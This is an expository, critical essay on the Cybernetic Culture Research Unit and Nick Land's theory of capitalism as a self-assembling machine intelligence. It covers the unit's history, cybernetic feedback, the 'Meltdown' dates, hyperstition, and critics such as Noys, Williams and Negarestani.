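# The CCRU's theory of capital as an emerging machine intelligence

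## The research unit, its texts and its sources

The Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU) was a collective of philosophers, writers and artists that began at Warwick University in England in the mid-1990s and faded out in the early 2000s. It is now associated with a theory of capitalism that one member, the philosopher Nick Land, had largely worked out before the unit existed. In Land's account, capitalism is an artificial intelligence that is building itself. Markets pay for technology, technology speeds up markets, and this loop gradually takes over the planning and decisions that people think are their own. He also claims that the finished intelligence already acts on the present from the future, and that it will discard humanity once it no longer needs human labour.

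### From Warwick to Leamington Spa

In *Renegade Academia*, the music critic Simon Reynolds (1999) traced the unit to 1995, when Warwick recruited Sadie Plant, a lecturer in cultural studies at Birmingham, as a research fellow and promised her a research centre of her own. Plant brought several Birmingham postgraduates with her and already had an ally at Warwick in Land, a philosophy lecturer with whom she had written.

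The group's own statement, Ccru's *Communique One* (1998), says in typical style that the unit triggered itself "retrochronically" (backwards in time) from October 1995. Some later accounts date its beginning to 1993 or 1994. Tony Durham's *Cyber seers* (1995) is evidence against those dates. It reported in June 1995 on Virtual Futures, a Warwick conference about philosophy and technology, and said that Plant was still at Birmingham and due to move to Warwick that autumn. The earlier dates probably refer to a circle that existed before the unit. Eric Cassidy, a doctoral student, told Durham that this circle consisted of Land, Plant and "70 per cent of the graduate school". Cassidy and two other postgraduates, Dan O'Hara and Otto Imken, ran the 1994 and 1995 Virtual Futures conferences, which the CCRU later counted among the events that brought it into being. The unit itself organised only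 the third, in May 1996.

Warwick never formally approved the unit. A research centre had to pass several committees and accept outside supervision, and Plant resigned in March 1997, before the paperwork was complete. Andrew Benjamin, the philosophy department's director of graduate studies, told Reynolds that officially the "CCRU didn't ever exist", but conceded that there was an office down the corridor with CCRU on the door and students meeting inside. Land directed the group for one more year. In October 1997 it held a conference called Virotechnics in Wolverhampton, 35 miles away. According to the members, the department had hastily scheduled a seminar that day for Land to explain the direction of the research, and he in effect had to resign to miss it. Reynolds gives the further reason that the department could not count Land's recent writing as philosophy when it reported its publications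 for assessment. Land left in 1998, and the group carried on from an office above a shop in Leamington Spa.

The CCRU has no definite end date. Its *Resume*, a list of its events and publications, goes up to a presentation in Toronto in October 2001. Mark Fisher, who had been a doctoral student in the group, said in a 2010 interview with Rowan Wilson, published in 2017 as *They Can Be Different in the Future Too*, that the CCRU "was never formally disbanded but then again it was never formally constituted".

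The CCRU had no formal constitution and so no membership list. In *The genealogy of Nick Land's anti-anthropocentric philosophy*, Stephen Overy (2015) counts Plant, Fisher, the musician Steve Goodman (Kode9) and Robin Mackay, who now publishes as Maya B. Kronic, among the core members. Overy counts the philosophers Ray Brassier and Iain Hamilton Grant and the music writer Kodwo Eshun among the affiliates.

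### Who wrote what, and when

Most of the theory of capital appears in five texts. The dates for Land's solo essays come from the list of sources in *Fanged Noumena*, his collected writings, which Urbanomic published in 2011. For "Cyberpositive", the date of the first airing comes from Reynolds, and the date of printing comes from Aphelis, an online archive of texts on technology and art.

| Text | Author | First delivered | First printed |
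|---|---|---|---|
| "Circuitries" | Land | – | 1992, in *Pli*, Warwick's philosophy journal |
| "Cyberpositive" | Plant and Land | 1992, at Pharmakon, a symposium on drug culture | 1994, in Matthew Fuller's anthology *Unnatural* |
| "Machinic Desire" | Land | – | 1993, in the journal *Textual Practice* |
| "Meltdown" | Land | May 1994, at Virtual Futures | 1997, in the CCRU's pamphlet series *Abstract Culture* |
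| "CyberGothic" | Land | – | 1998, in the Routledge volume *Virtual Futures* |

Three of the five texts were in print before October 1995, and Land had already delivered a fourth as a talk. "Meltdown" is the one most easily mistaken for a CCRU text because the unit printed it, but it is Land's and predates the unit by more than a year. Only "Cyberpositive" carries Plant's name. The essay is fierce, declaring everything cyberpositive "an enemy of mankind", but Reynolds found Plant much more ambivalent than Land in conversation. She had supported the miners' strike of the 1980s and still called it painful when a community was discarded, even though she had come to see such losses as a kind of evolution. It would be a mistake to attribute the views in Land's solo essays to her. The essay is also easy to confuse with a 437-page book titled *Cyberpositive*, which the art collective Orphan Drift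 compiled in 1995 from many people's writings, including Plant's and Land's.

The other members' work is mostly tangential to the theory of capital. Fisher's Warwick thesis, *Flatline Constructs*, reads cyberpunk novels together with cybernetics and Gothic fiction, and argues that the distinction between the living and the non-living breaks down in a culture of self-regulating machines. Anna Greenspan's Warwick thesis, *Capitalism's Transcendental Time Machine*, compares Immanuel Kant's account of time as a form that the mind brings to experience with the clock time by which capitalism measures work. Goodman and Eshun worked on music, above all jungle, a fast British dance music made from chopped-up samples. Fisher told Wilson that jungle was the model for the group's prose.

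One collective essay, "Swarmachines", bears directly on Land's argument. It ends with the boast "alienated and loving it". Marxists say that capitalism alienates workers by cutting them off from something properly human. According to Reynolds, Fisher replied that this complaint presupposes an authentic essence for capitalism to take away, and that there never was one because everything is already synthetic. This is a respectable philosophical point on its own, but it does not show that people lose nothing when their work or their town disappears, since they can be worse off without having had an essence.

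### Desire without a person

In *Escape Velocities*, published in e-flux, Alex Williams describes Land's thought as a mixture of cybernetics, the philosophy of Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, complexity science, rave culture and cyberpunk pulp.

In *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), the philosopher Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Guattari attacked the idea that desire is a wish for something missing. On that view, a person wants coffee in the morning because they lack it. Deleuze and Guattari start from connections instead, and treat desire as a process of assembly. A nervous system, caffeine, a kettle, a roasting plant and a plantation connect and produce a habit, a trade, and a "coffee drinker" who thinks the wanting is a private matter. Overy describes the corresponding method as studying what desire has produced rather than what it represents.

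Land emphasised one consequence, that such production is "not qualified by humanity". The definition does not confine desire to people, so a market or a machine can have it too. The later argument depends on this step, which is easy to grant too quickly. Someone who agrees that markets assemble things has agreed only that markets desire in the new sense. It is still an open question whether markets want anything in the way a person wants to get out of the rain.

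*Anti-Oedipus* also supplied two useful terms, deterritorialization and reterritorialization. Imagine a farm labourer who works for one landowner and lives by the customs of the village. When factory wages draw the labourer to the city, any employer can hire them, anyone can buy the cottage, and the village's customs no longer decide whom they marry. Deleuze and Guattari call this loosening deterritorialization. A few years later, a mortgage, a family and a passport tie the same person down again, which is reterritorialization. They hold that capitalism constantly does both. According to the editors' introduction to Land's collected writings, Land had already turned this idea into an accusation in a 1988 essay, which argued that the family and the nation-state hold back trade and migration that would otherwise dissolve tribe and kin. Land later called everything that holds them back, from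 the self to the state, "the human security system".

Deleuze and Guattari also ask which path is revolutionary. They consider withdrawal from the world market, which the economist Samir Amin had recommended to poor countries, then ask whether it might be better to do the opposite and go further with the market's own movement. Plant explained the idea to Reynolds as "you encourage them to go fast as possible". Reynolds places it in *A Thousand Plateaus*, the 1980 sequel, but the passage is in *Anti-Oedipus*, as Fisher said. The difference matters because the sequel repeatedly warns against loosening things too fast, and Land complained that these warnings threatened to "cripple and domesticate" the whole achievement.

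A few lines framed as questions are weak support for a political position. Deleuze and Guattari themselves argue that capital rebuilds the structures it dissolves, so more market might simply bring more dissolving and more rebuilding. Fisher came to think so after working in the public sector under Tony Blair. He told Wilson that "pseudo-marketization" there had produced a pervasive bureaucracy, whereas the theory had led him to expect structures to dissolve.

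### Two kinds of feedback

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics in the 1940s as the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Its basic object is the loop, in which a system's output returns as input. If a room is two degrees too cold and a thermostat-controlled heater halves the gap every ten minutes, the gap shrinks to one degree, then a half, then a quarter. This is negative feedback, in which the output counteracts the deviation and the system settles.

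When a microphone is placed in front of its own loudspeaker, it picks up a faint hum, the amplifier returns the hum louder, and the microphone picks that up in turn. Within a second or two, the loudspeaker is howling. This is positive feedback, in which the output reinforces the change. If each pass round the loop multiplies a sound's strength by a factor *k*, then after *n* passes a sound of strength *d* has strength *d* × *k*ⁿ. With *k* at 1.5, ten passes make it almost sixty times stronger. Positive feedback produces this runaway growth only when *k* is above one. If the volume is turned down until *k* is below one, the same microphone in the same place doesn't howl. Even when *k* is above one, the growth eventually stops because the amplifier has a maximum power.

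Wiener preferred negative feedback, which stabilizes a system as a thermostat does. Reynolds explains Plant and Land's coinage "cyberpositive" as a reversal of that preference: they favored positive feedback, the kind that makes a microphone howl, and in particular the tendency of markets to generate disorder and break down structures of control. Wiener used "positive" for feedback that amplifies a change, whether or not the result is welcome. Plant and Land disagreed with him about the value of this mechanism but did not alter the mechanism itself, so any limits engineers know for such loops also apply to their account.

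### Fiction used as theory

Cyberpunk is the science fiction of the 1980s about computer networks, huge corporations and bodies fitted with hardware. William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* and the films *Blade Runner* and *The Terminator* mattered most to the group. Its canon also included *Apocalypse Now*, a film about the Vietnam War. Fisher told Wilson that Land's essays set Deleuze and Guattari "on the same plane" as these works.

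Plant considered novelists "more reliable witnesses" than theorists because, in her view, they had no agenda. The CCRU gave a more ambitious reason in a "Short Prehistory" from 1999, which distinguished classic science fiction, where people plan a far future and machines remain their tools, from cyberpunk, where the near future grows out of consequences that nobody intended. Its example was the millennium bug. Programmers had stored years as two digits, so at the end of 1999 many computers would be unable to tell 2000 from 1900. Companies spent enormous sums on failures that had not yet happened, and the CCRU concluded that "capitalist reality is indistinguishable from fiction". That conclusion goes too far. Expectations do move money, as when rumours of a new railway station raise house prices, but the two-digit dates were a real fault, and the spending went largely on repairing them.

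Theory-fiction, the group's word for its own writing, makes philosophical claims through invented scenes, characters and jargon. In a conversation with Geert Lovink, *Everything was to be done. All the adventures are still there*, Eshun traced the practice to J. G. Ballard's *The Atrocity Exhibition* (1970) and to Marshall McLuhan's advice to use concepts as probes to find out what is possible. Fisher claimed that Land took seriously the demand that a theory do more than represent the world, in an essay excerpted in This Cage Is Worms' blog post *Mark Fisher on Nick Land* (2013).

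The cultural historian Judith Williamson argued with the group in public several times. She told Reynolds that its members took ideas from chaos theory about physical processes, used them as metaphors, and then denied that they were metaphors. "A lot of things are exciting, but is it true?" she asked. Goodman answered that the same patterns really do occur at every scale, from geology to culture. That claim needs evidence at each scale.

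A patient reader can still read the essays as arguments. Overy observes that Land came to judge texts less by logic and more by predictive ability, which at least suggests a way to test them. In *Fanged Noumena*, the editors summarise one of Land's scenarios as a worldwide "cyberpositive circuit" that reaches infinite density in 2012. The scenario failed as a forecast, and if it is read as a fictional scene instead, it predicts nothing and so cannot count as evidence.

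More often a claim has no date to check, and the reader has to restate it in plain terms. "Cyberpositive" opens, in the text that Aphelis reproduces, with the lines "Catastrophe is the past coming apart. Anastrophe is the future coming together." It then lists troubles that include global warming, HIV, software viruses, refugees and burning cities. In plain terms, Plant and Land are claiming that what looks like breakdown to people inside a social order is the assembly of a different order. This claim is definite and could be true, but the list does not support it, because a society that was merely falling apart would have the same troubles. To favour assembly over collapse, Plant and Land need a mechanism that builds while it destroys, and they offer positive feedback in markets.

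## How feedback is said to make capital intelligent

Ordinary positive feedback doesn't build anything new. It can make a loudspeaker howl, for example, but the loudspeaker stays the same. In "Circuitries", Land therefore distinguishes three kinds of circuit where Wiener had two. A stabilization circuit is Wiener's negative feedback. A short-range runaway circuit amplifies change in an unsustainable burst, then collapses. A long-range runaway circuit also amplifies change, but it keeps going and redesigns the system with each round.

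Land complains that earlier cyberneticians recognised only short bursts of positive feedback. He quotes the philosopher Kenneth Sayre, who wrote in 1976 that unchecked positive feedback ends by destroying the system. Land's own examples of long-range runaway are Nietzsche's will to power, Freud's death drive and the "dissipative structures" of the chemist Ilya Prigogine. Of these, only Prigogine's structures are measurable. When a pan of oil is heated from below, the liquid organises itself into a regular pattern of rolling cells, which lasts as long as the heat flows. The pattern forms without a designer, but the cells do not go on to redesign themselves.

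An example with invented numbers (not Land's) shows how much the long-range circuit requires. In a case of stabilization, a mill has 120 looms in a town that buys only as much cloth as 100 looms make. The owner scraps half the surplus looms every year, so the number falls to 110, then 105, and settles near 100. In a second case, the mill has 100 looms and enough customers for the cloth of 300, and the owner reinvests enough profit to increase the number of looms by half each year.

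| Year | Looms | Looms the customers can support, if demand is fixed | If better looms raise demand by 20% a year | If better looms double demand every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 1 | 150 | 300 | 360 | 600 |
| 2 | 225 | 300 | 432 | 1,200 |
| 3 | 338 | 300 | 518 | 2,400 |
| 4 | 506 | 300 | 622 | 4,800 |
| 5 | 759 | 300 | 746 | 9,600 |

With fixed demand, the mill outgrows its customers in the third year and fails, which is a short-range runaway. If better looms make cloth cheaper and demand doubles every year, the mill grows no faster but never reaches its limit. With a 20 per cent improvement, the boom lasts only until the fifth year. If the looms multiply by *k* each year and the limit multiplies by *m*, the mill survives for *n* years only if (*k*/*m*)ⁿ stays below 3. Whenever *m* is smaller than *k*, growth ends. Long-range runaway therefore needs redesign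 that keeps lifting the limits at least as fast as the system grows, indefinitely. For the first four years, the mill with 20 per cent improvements looks exactly like the mill that never fails, so an observer cannot tell from a long record of rapid growth which kind of runaway it is.

### From profit to intelligence

Land does not number his steps, and he surrounds them with film scenes and verse. Put in order, the argument of "Circuitries" and "Machinic Desire" runs like this:

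1. Some positive feedback redesigns the system it runs through and so does not burn out.
2. Capital is feedback of this kind. Profit pays for machines, better machines bring new profit, and owners who stop reinvesting lose to owners who continue.
3. Nobody has to steer, because the results of each round set the conditions for the next.
4. Investors use prices to decide which redesigns to pay for, so the circuit processes information about what people can make and sell.
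5. Anything that takes in information, tries alternatives and keeps what works is intelligent, whether or not anyone is thinking.
6. Capital is therefore an intelligence, and a growing one.

The claim about reinvestment explains why Land has little interest in greed. He describes a rich person trying to double ten billion dollars as a "servo-mechanism", a part that carries out a correction in a larger machine. If this owner retires, another takes over. That is plausible where competition is fierce, but less so for a monopolist, who can be lazy without losing to a rival.

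Land regards orders as a sign that a circuit is working badly, whereas people usually imagine control as a master giving orders. He sees planning as a way of tying the future to the past. Graphics chips are a good example, though not one of his, of development that no one planned. Companies developed them to sell video games, the sales paid for faster chips, and researchers then found that the chips were well suited to training AI.

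Prices are central to the claim that markets process information. When frost destroys part of Brazil's coffee crop, the price rises, cafés waste less and growers elsewhere plant more, although few of these people need to know about the frost. Economists since Friedrich Hayek have made this point. Land adds that a price combines a technical question, whether anyone can make the thing, with a commercial one, whether making it would pay. He concludes that markets are the economy's "immanent intelligence", and that removing them to rescue the economy would be like removing the cortex to free someone from false beliefs. This overstates the case. Markets process a great deal of information, but they miss some of it. A hungry person with no money does not affect the price of bread, and a factory can pollute a river without the damage entering any price. Other parts of the economy process information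 too, as when large companies coordinate thousands of people internally by plan.

Land can call this intelligence because he defines thought by what it does. "Thought is a function of the real, something that matter can do," he writes. An ant colony that finds a short path to food would count as thinking, and so would natural selection. Williams, in e-flux, reports an objection by Brassier: if thought is only one more difference among things, then everything thinks to some extent. Calling capital intelligent would then hardly distinguish it from a river. Land's best reply is that intelligence comes in degrees, and that a market solves far more kinds of problem than a river does.

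Even so, an economy that solves problems differs from the systems that AI laboratories build. Tuomas (2022), in *Akseleracijos ekstazė* (The Ecstasy of Acceleration), quotes an interview in which Land said that capitalism and artificial intelligence are the same process. The six steps support only the weaker claim that markets solve problems and, among other things, fund AI.

### Where Land departs from Deleuze and Guattari

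In *Anti-Oedipus*, Deleuze and Guattari call capitalism's system of rules an axiomatic. Older societies told people whom to marry and which god to fear. Capitalist rules are more like the axioms of algebra, which work whatever the letters stand for. The capitalist rules govern only how labor and money combine, whoever the worker is and whatever the sum. Deleuze and Guattari add that such an axiomatic is not a technical machine, "not even an automatic or cybernetic machine". They thought officials and administrators had to keep adjusting the rules.

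Land calls the remark "almost Hegelian in its preposterous humanism". In his view the axiomatic is already a form of automation, though a rather trivial one compared with what will follow. Removing the officials is a large change, because they were the part of the system that people could still run. Land gives little argument for it beyond his general view that everything is cybernetic.

Land also changes how capitalism's two movements relate to each other. In "Machinic Desire" he pairs deterritorialization (loosening) with positive feedback and reterritorialization (tying down) with negative feedback. Deleuze and Guattari hold that capitalism does both at once, but Land identifies capital with deterritorialization alone and attributes reterritorialization to its enemies. Tuomas finds this reading selective and convenient, and it does assume an answer to whether capital needs what holds it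 back.

The warnings in *A Thousand Plateaus* conflict with this reading. Deleuze and Guattari wrote that people who tear down every structure at once may bring the structures back "heavier than ever", or destroy themselves. They treated National Socialism as the extreme case, a state taken over by an impulse towards its own death. In "Making it with Death", Land asks, "Does anyone really think that Nazism is like letting go?" He argues that the Nazis were obsessed with order, and that they revered a leader, looked for enemies everywhere, confined women to reproduction and persecuted nomadic minorities.

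This is somewhat convincing as a description of Nazi morality, but it does not refute the general warning. A process that dissolves everything may dissolve what it depends on, as the mill does when it outgrows its customers. To dismiss that possibility, Land would have to show that capital is a long-range runaway, which he cannot do with a point about the Nazis.

### The dates in "Meltdown"

In "Meltdown", Land dates ten thresholds in the process: 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. Each gap is half the one before, shrinking from 256 years to one. If the halving continued, the remaining gaps would add up to one year, so infinitely many thresholds would fall before 2012.

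Land does not say what the thresholds measure. If some quantity doubled at each of them, then by year *t* it would have reached 512/(2012 − *t*) times its size in 1500. Money at compound interest behaves differently: it doubles at equal intervals, and on no date does it become infinite. Growth of the kind in Land's list has a rate that rises in proportion to the size already reached, so it does become infinite on a definite date. The series is a good picture of long-range runaway in which redesign never fails. (Land calls the curve "logistic", which in mathematics means growth that levels off, so he may have been punning on logistics.)

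The series is worthless as evidence. Land chose an end year and a first gap, then calculated the other dates from them. He attaches no event to any of the dates, and a reader can always find some that fit. The series includes 1948, when Wiener published *Cybernetics*, but 1947 would have looked just as good, because engineers demonstrated the transistor that year. When Land gave the talk in May 1994, five of the ten dates were still in the future. A proper test would start with something measurable, such as computing power per dollar, and check whether each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

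Benjamin Noys (2014), in *Malign Velocities*, cautions that Land meant 2012 as a hyperstition, a fiction that helps to make itself real. Either way, the missed date does not refute the argument about feedback, because technology and markets could speed each other up without reaching infinity in any particular year.

### "Teleoplexy", the later version

Land restated the theory, without a timetable, in "Teleoplexy" (2014), twenty years after "Meltdown". The essay appeared in Mackay and Avanessian's anthology *#ACCELERATE#*. By then the position was called accelerationism, Noys's name for the idea that the radical response to capitalism is to push it further.

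Land's current account of the loop is much clearer than the one he gave in the 1990s. It begins with the economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, who described production as roundabout. Someone who stops catching fish by hand and spends a week making a net eats less now in order to catch more later. Making the net is both a form of saving and an improvement in technology, so Land treats economics and technology as two sides of one process.

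"Teleoplexy" is Land's word for what happens to purposes in the loop. A company buys machines to make goods, but after a while it sells goods to afford the next machines, so the means has become the end. Land says the strength of this self-reinforcement is "indistinguishable from intelligence", and associates it with complexity, efficiency and the capacity to get things done. He also accepts an obligation that his earlier essays avoided, writing that accelerationism "has eventually to measure it (or disintegrate trying)".

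He gives three reasons why prices, the obvious instrument, measure it badly. They record how buyers and sellers compare things, without any fixed unit. They include bets on things that do not exist yet. And the market is part of what it values, so an estimate can change the thing estimated, as when a rising share price lets a company raise the money it needs to grow. Statistics also have gaps. A home computer or 3D printer may be productive equipment, but the accounts list it as a consumer good.

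These sensible cautions leave the theory with no measurement. Land makes the problem worse by concluding that only the finished intelligence could fully understand itself, which seems to put the matter beyond any human test. Yet he allows in the same essay that research could disconfirm the theory, and that a full negative answer would amount to an ecological theory of the Anthropocene, the period in which human activity reshapes the planet. Tuomas challenges Land on this point, setting the climate crisis against his vision of technological take-off. A warming planet may be a limit that redesign does not lift in time. Land himself says that only extremely unusual explosions last, so he has to show that capital is one of them.

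### Does capital need the state?

Williams argues in e-flux that capitalism rebuilds what it dissolves, as when Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan deregulated markets while promoting an almost Victorian idea of the family. If capitalism regularly produces such attachments to tradition, they cannot simply be outside obstacles that slow it down.

Noys traces Land's faith in markets to the historian Fernand Braudel, who opposed local markets, where people dealt face to face, to capitalism, the opaque, speculative business of monopolists. Land kept the contrast but gave markets the opacity and speculation that Braudel found in capitalism. Noys also points to Night City, the lawless district in *Neuromancer*. Gibson compares it to an experiment by a bored researcher with a thumb on the fast-forward button, which implies that somebody set it up. Real markets depend on courts and currencies, and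 the internet grew out of a network funded by the US military.

Land later answers that he expects governments to be involved. An explosion must be controlled if it is to last, and in "Teleoplexy" he treats regulation as the normal business of modern societies. A state that trains engineers and enforces contracts can therefore be part of the circuit. This is a good reply, but Land goes on to admit that states, intelligence agencies and large companies could change the course of development or even abort it. That contradicts his 1992 description of the danger as "inexorable".

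### Speed and novelty

Williams objects to Land in e-flux that life under capitalism moves quickly, but only within rules that never change, above all the rule of accumulating for the sake of accumulating. Patricia Reed, writing in Mackay and Avanessian's anthology, compares the situation to a fairground ride that spins its passengers and leaves them where they started. Noys gives the example of Black workers in Detroit's car plants in the 1970s, who disputed the talk of high-tech production because what management called automation was often the old assembly line running faster.

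Land had anticipated part of this. In "Machinic Desire", he criticises the philosopher Jean-François Lyotard for treating growth as a mere change of scale, and he defines long-range runaway by redesign, whatever its speed. The disagreement is then about the facts. Williams wrote in the early 2010s that innovation had stalled and people could hope for little more than slightly better gadgets. Progress in AI since then makes that judgement look badly wrong.

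His point about fixed rules has held up better, though it proves less than he thinks. Natural selection has only ever kept what reproduces, and that one unchanging test produced wings, eyes and brains. A market that always selects for profit could likewise keep producing new things, but it apparently has no way to reject profit as the test.

### Acting without reasons

The philosopher Reza Negarestani has raised two objections to the idea of machine-like capital. In the earlier one, which Williams summarises in e-flux, he argues that the runaway process Land describes depends on computation, and that computers work in separate steps with rounded numbers while nature is continuous. In a system like the weather, tiny rounding errors grow until the model no longer matches the world. This limits prediction, but computers can still be useful and powerful. Weather forecasts work for several days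 despite the rounding, and a chess program can beat its opponent without simulating the opponent's brain.

Negarestani later objected, in TripleAmpersand Journal's *A Darkness unto Itself* (2026), that a system can act and reorganise itself without ever taking part in the practice of giving, criticising and revising reasons. He was answering a proposal for a self-organising factory that its designers could not see into, but the objection applies equally to Land's theory. When the price of a medicine doubles, the people who set it can explain why, hear that the explanation is poor, and change their minds, but the market cannot. For Negarestani, a rational agent need not understand itself completely, but it must be able to reconsider the terms on which it acts.

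He also concedes that current AI shows the ability to act can keep growing without this kind of rationality, and that his own earlier account of how artificial minds would develop no longer looks probable. This helps Land. He never thought that capital gave reasons, and he considered judgement a philosophers' fiction, so he can accept the whole distinction. A system that acts effectively without reasons may still be powerful and dangerous to anyone in its way.

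But Land also claims that thinking itself will improve, beyond any gain in power. In "Circuitries" he writes that human brains are to thinking "what mediaeval villages were to engineering", cramped places where the real work had barely begun. Feedback in markets supports only the claim that capital acts more effectively.

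## How the future is said to build itself and replace humanity

In "Machinic Desire", Land writes that what people take for the history of capitalism is "an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligent space", which must assemble itself entirely from the resources of its enemy, humanity. Someone who accepts the whole argument about feedback might still doubt that the invasion comes from the future. A loop from profit to machines and back to profit moves forward in time like any other process, yet Land describes its result as arriving before its causes. He could mean this literally, in a special sense taken from Deleuze, or as a description of how expectations work in markets.

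### Three meanings of "an invasion from the future"

On the literal reading, which Land's wording often suggests, a later event causes an earlier one. In "Circuitries" he says that people are programmed from a place where "Cyberia", the machine world to come, has already happened, and he calls schizophrenics prisoners of war from the future. He gives no evidence for either remark, and the second uses other people's illness to serve his story. Nobody has confirmed a case of backward causation, and nothing in Land's account of capitalism requires one, since each machine he mentions can be explained by earlier events.

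Land later rejected the naive idea of time travel, as Moioli (2020) explains in *Pensare sull'orlo del collasso* (Thinking at the Edge of Collapse). Moioli finds two claims at the core of the theory, that the future is as fully given as the past and that it interferes with the present. Many philosophers accept something like the first claim because they think all times are equally real. But the second doesn't follow, since the past and future could be equally real even if causes only ever came before their effects.

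Deleuze's idea of the virtual offers a more careful version. The virtual is real and has effects without being actual. In "CyberGothic", Land calls the virtual future "the abstract motor of the actual" and denies that it is a present located later in time. A marble in a bowl roughly illustrates what this could mean. Wherever someone releases the marble, it ends at the bottom, so the lowest point explains something about every possible path, even before a marble reaches it. But the bottom doesn't pull the marble, which moves at each moment because of gravity and the slope under it.

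Land prefers to compare history to an egg, with machine intelligence as the thing that is hatching. But an egg develops towards a definite result only because it carries genes from hens that were once eggs themselves. No earlier economy has hatched a machine intelligence and passed on the instructions. Capital must therefore be more like the marble rolling down a slope, and Land's prediction depends on whether the slope leads where he says it does.

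He thinks this is visible in what he calls convergence, in which separate lines of development, such as economics, evolutionary theory and AI research, run together as the end approaches. Convergence can be good evidence. If a hundred isolated planets had all developed markets and all ended up with machine rule, we could reasonably suspect that markets lead to machine rule. But historians can't make that comparison, because they have only one world economy to study and it is still developing.

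The third reading is ordinary anticipation, and Land states it best in "Hypervirus" (1995), an essay full of stuttered syllables, binary digits and strings of DNA letters. Despite this style, he makes it clear that hype lets companies sell products on the strength of what they will become, and that anticipating a trend speeds it up. He writes in "No Future", a talk from the same year, that "tomorrow is already on sale."

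Suppose a chip factory costs £100 million and will be worth £150 million if it opens, but nothing if it doesn't. Ten investors are each considering a £10 million share. If they think the factory has a 50 per cent chance of opening, a share is worth £7.5 million on average, so they all refuse and the factory never opens. Then a magazine runs an excited article about the coming age of chips, and the investors raise their estimate to 80 per cent. A share is now worth £12 million on average, so they all pay, the factory opens, and the article has helped to make its own forecast true.

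Now suppose the factory's design has a flaw that nobody can detect until the machines are switched on. The investors read the same article, make the same estimate and pay the same money, but the factory fails. They behave the same way in both cases, although the futures differ. They acted on a belief they already held, so the future did not cause their behaviour.

Anticipation is the reading that Land can defend. It shows that capital can speed itself up, but not that the outcome is settled, which the word "invasion" suggests. Expecting an outcome can also lead people to prevent it. Companies that expected the millennium bug to wreck their computers paid to repair them, and a government that expects machines to displace its citizens can tax the machines or ban them. To show that the outcome is already on its way, and not just that investors expect it, Land needs the virtual reading, which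 requires independent evidence about the slope.

Tyler, in *The Future Takes Care of Itself*, similarly objects that in Land's work "a historical tendency is inflated into an ontological principle", meaning that Land treats a pattern in events as a being with powers of its own. Tyler adds that labour, law and colonial violence fade from view as a result. For example, if a board closes a plant because it expects robots to be cheaper next year, the directors made that decision and could have made another. Saying that the future closed the plant plays down their responsibility. Tyler still thinks that Land captured a real feeling that technical systems now change faster than anyone can deliberate about them.

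### Hyperstition

O'Sullivan's *Accelerationism, Hyperstition and Myth-Science* credits Land with coining the word hyperstition, although its origin is uncertain. Ccru's *Glossary* defines it as an "element of effective culture that makes itself real" through fictional quantities that work as "time-travelling potentials". It also describes hyperstition as a "coincidence intensifier" and a call to the Old Ones, the monstrous gods of H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories.

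The definition combines anticipation with the stranger idea of influence from the future, and Land kept both parts. In an interview in *Delphi Carstens Hyperstition Tedx* (Carstens, 2013), he described hyperstition as a positive feedback circuit that includes culture, and as an experimental science of self-fulfilling prophecies. His examples were economic confidence, the special destiny that believers assigned to Jerusalem, and the fictional idea of cyberspace, which he said attracted the investment that made it a real technology. He also said that hints from the Old Ones reach people "out of the future".

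The cyberspace example is weaker than it looks. Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984) described a shared visual space of data before the World Wide Web existed, but Moioli notes no proof exists that the internet's developers took anything from Gibson. A bank run is a safer example. As the online magazine 421 points out, the rumour of a run causes people to withdraw their money, and the real run follows, so time isn't reversed.

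Moioli thinks that hyperstition differs from a self-fulfilling prophecy because it also works backwards. For example, Gibson became the web's ancestor only once the web existed. This is true, but only the description of the past changed. In the same way, the war of 1914 became the First World War only when there was a second, which did not change what had happened in it.

The group's example of a full loop in time is a story, *Lemurian Time War*. Its narrator reports that in 1958 the novelist William Burroughs opened an old book in a private library in New York and recognised it as one he had yet to write. He published it in 1987, but a pirate had copied it out by hand three centuries earlier. (Burroughs did publish a story with the same title that year.) Ccru introduce the tale as partly fictionalised and "extremely implausible", so it would be unfair to treat it as evidence they offered.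 It illustrates the idea that potentials are active before anyone realises them, but gives no reason to believe that idea.

Martel, in a University of Chicago dissertation, calls the theory underdeveloped and says that it relies on handwaving. Its largest gap is that it doesn't explain why most fictions don't come true. Flying cars, for example, have had decades of publicity without becoming a common way to travel. Land told Carstens that hyperstition succeeds under "favorable" circumstances "whose exact nature requires further investigation". Until someone identifies those circumstances, the theory can explain any success, but only after it happens.

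### Skynet, replicants and Wintermute

The *Terminator* films supplied the image of a machine that causes its own creation. In the first film, from 1984, a military AI called Skynet sends a killer robot back in time to murder the mother of the man who will lead the human resistance. In the 1991 sequel, engineers are developing Skynet from a chip they recovered from that robot. Skynet therefore exists because it sent part of itself into the past, and nobody ever invented the chip. This loop depends on a time machine, and it doesn't make the future inevitable, since the heroes of the sequel destroy the chip to stop Skynet.

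*Blade Runner* (1982) added disguise. Its replicants are manufactured workers who look human, and "Machinic Desire" opens with the scene in which an examiner watches a suspect's pupils for signs of emotion and asks about his mother. The suspect shoots him. Land imagines the replicants coming out of hiding to overthrow the human security system. (In the film they have a more modest aim, which is to live longer than the four years their makers allowed them.)

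Land describes the human security system as a set of enclosures called "pods", or Politically Organized Defensive Systems. The state is the largest, with the family and the individual self inside it, and each has a boundary and an authority that decides what may cross. In every pod, he says, the outside must pass by way of the inside, meaning that things can enter only in a form the pod accepts. For example, a migrant must become a visa holder to enter a country, and an impulse must become "what I want" to enter a person's life.

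Land took part of this picture from Sigmund Freud, who imagined a simple organism with a tough outer layer that protected it from outside shocks but not from its own drives. Land concludes that the system is weakest against whatever people mistake for their own wishes. For example, someone who checks a phone two hundred times a day would say they use it by choice, and would resist a stranger who tried to take it away. In Land's terms, the system has let an invader in because the person mistakes the urge to check the phone for their own wish.

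This describes some products quite well, but the phrase "human security system" is too broad. It covers both a bedroom door and a secret police force. If a person's sanity, a child's home and a dictatorship all count as security, then the fact that a process breaks through security is no reason to welcome or regret it.

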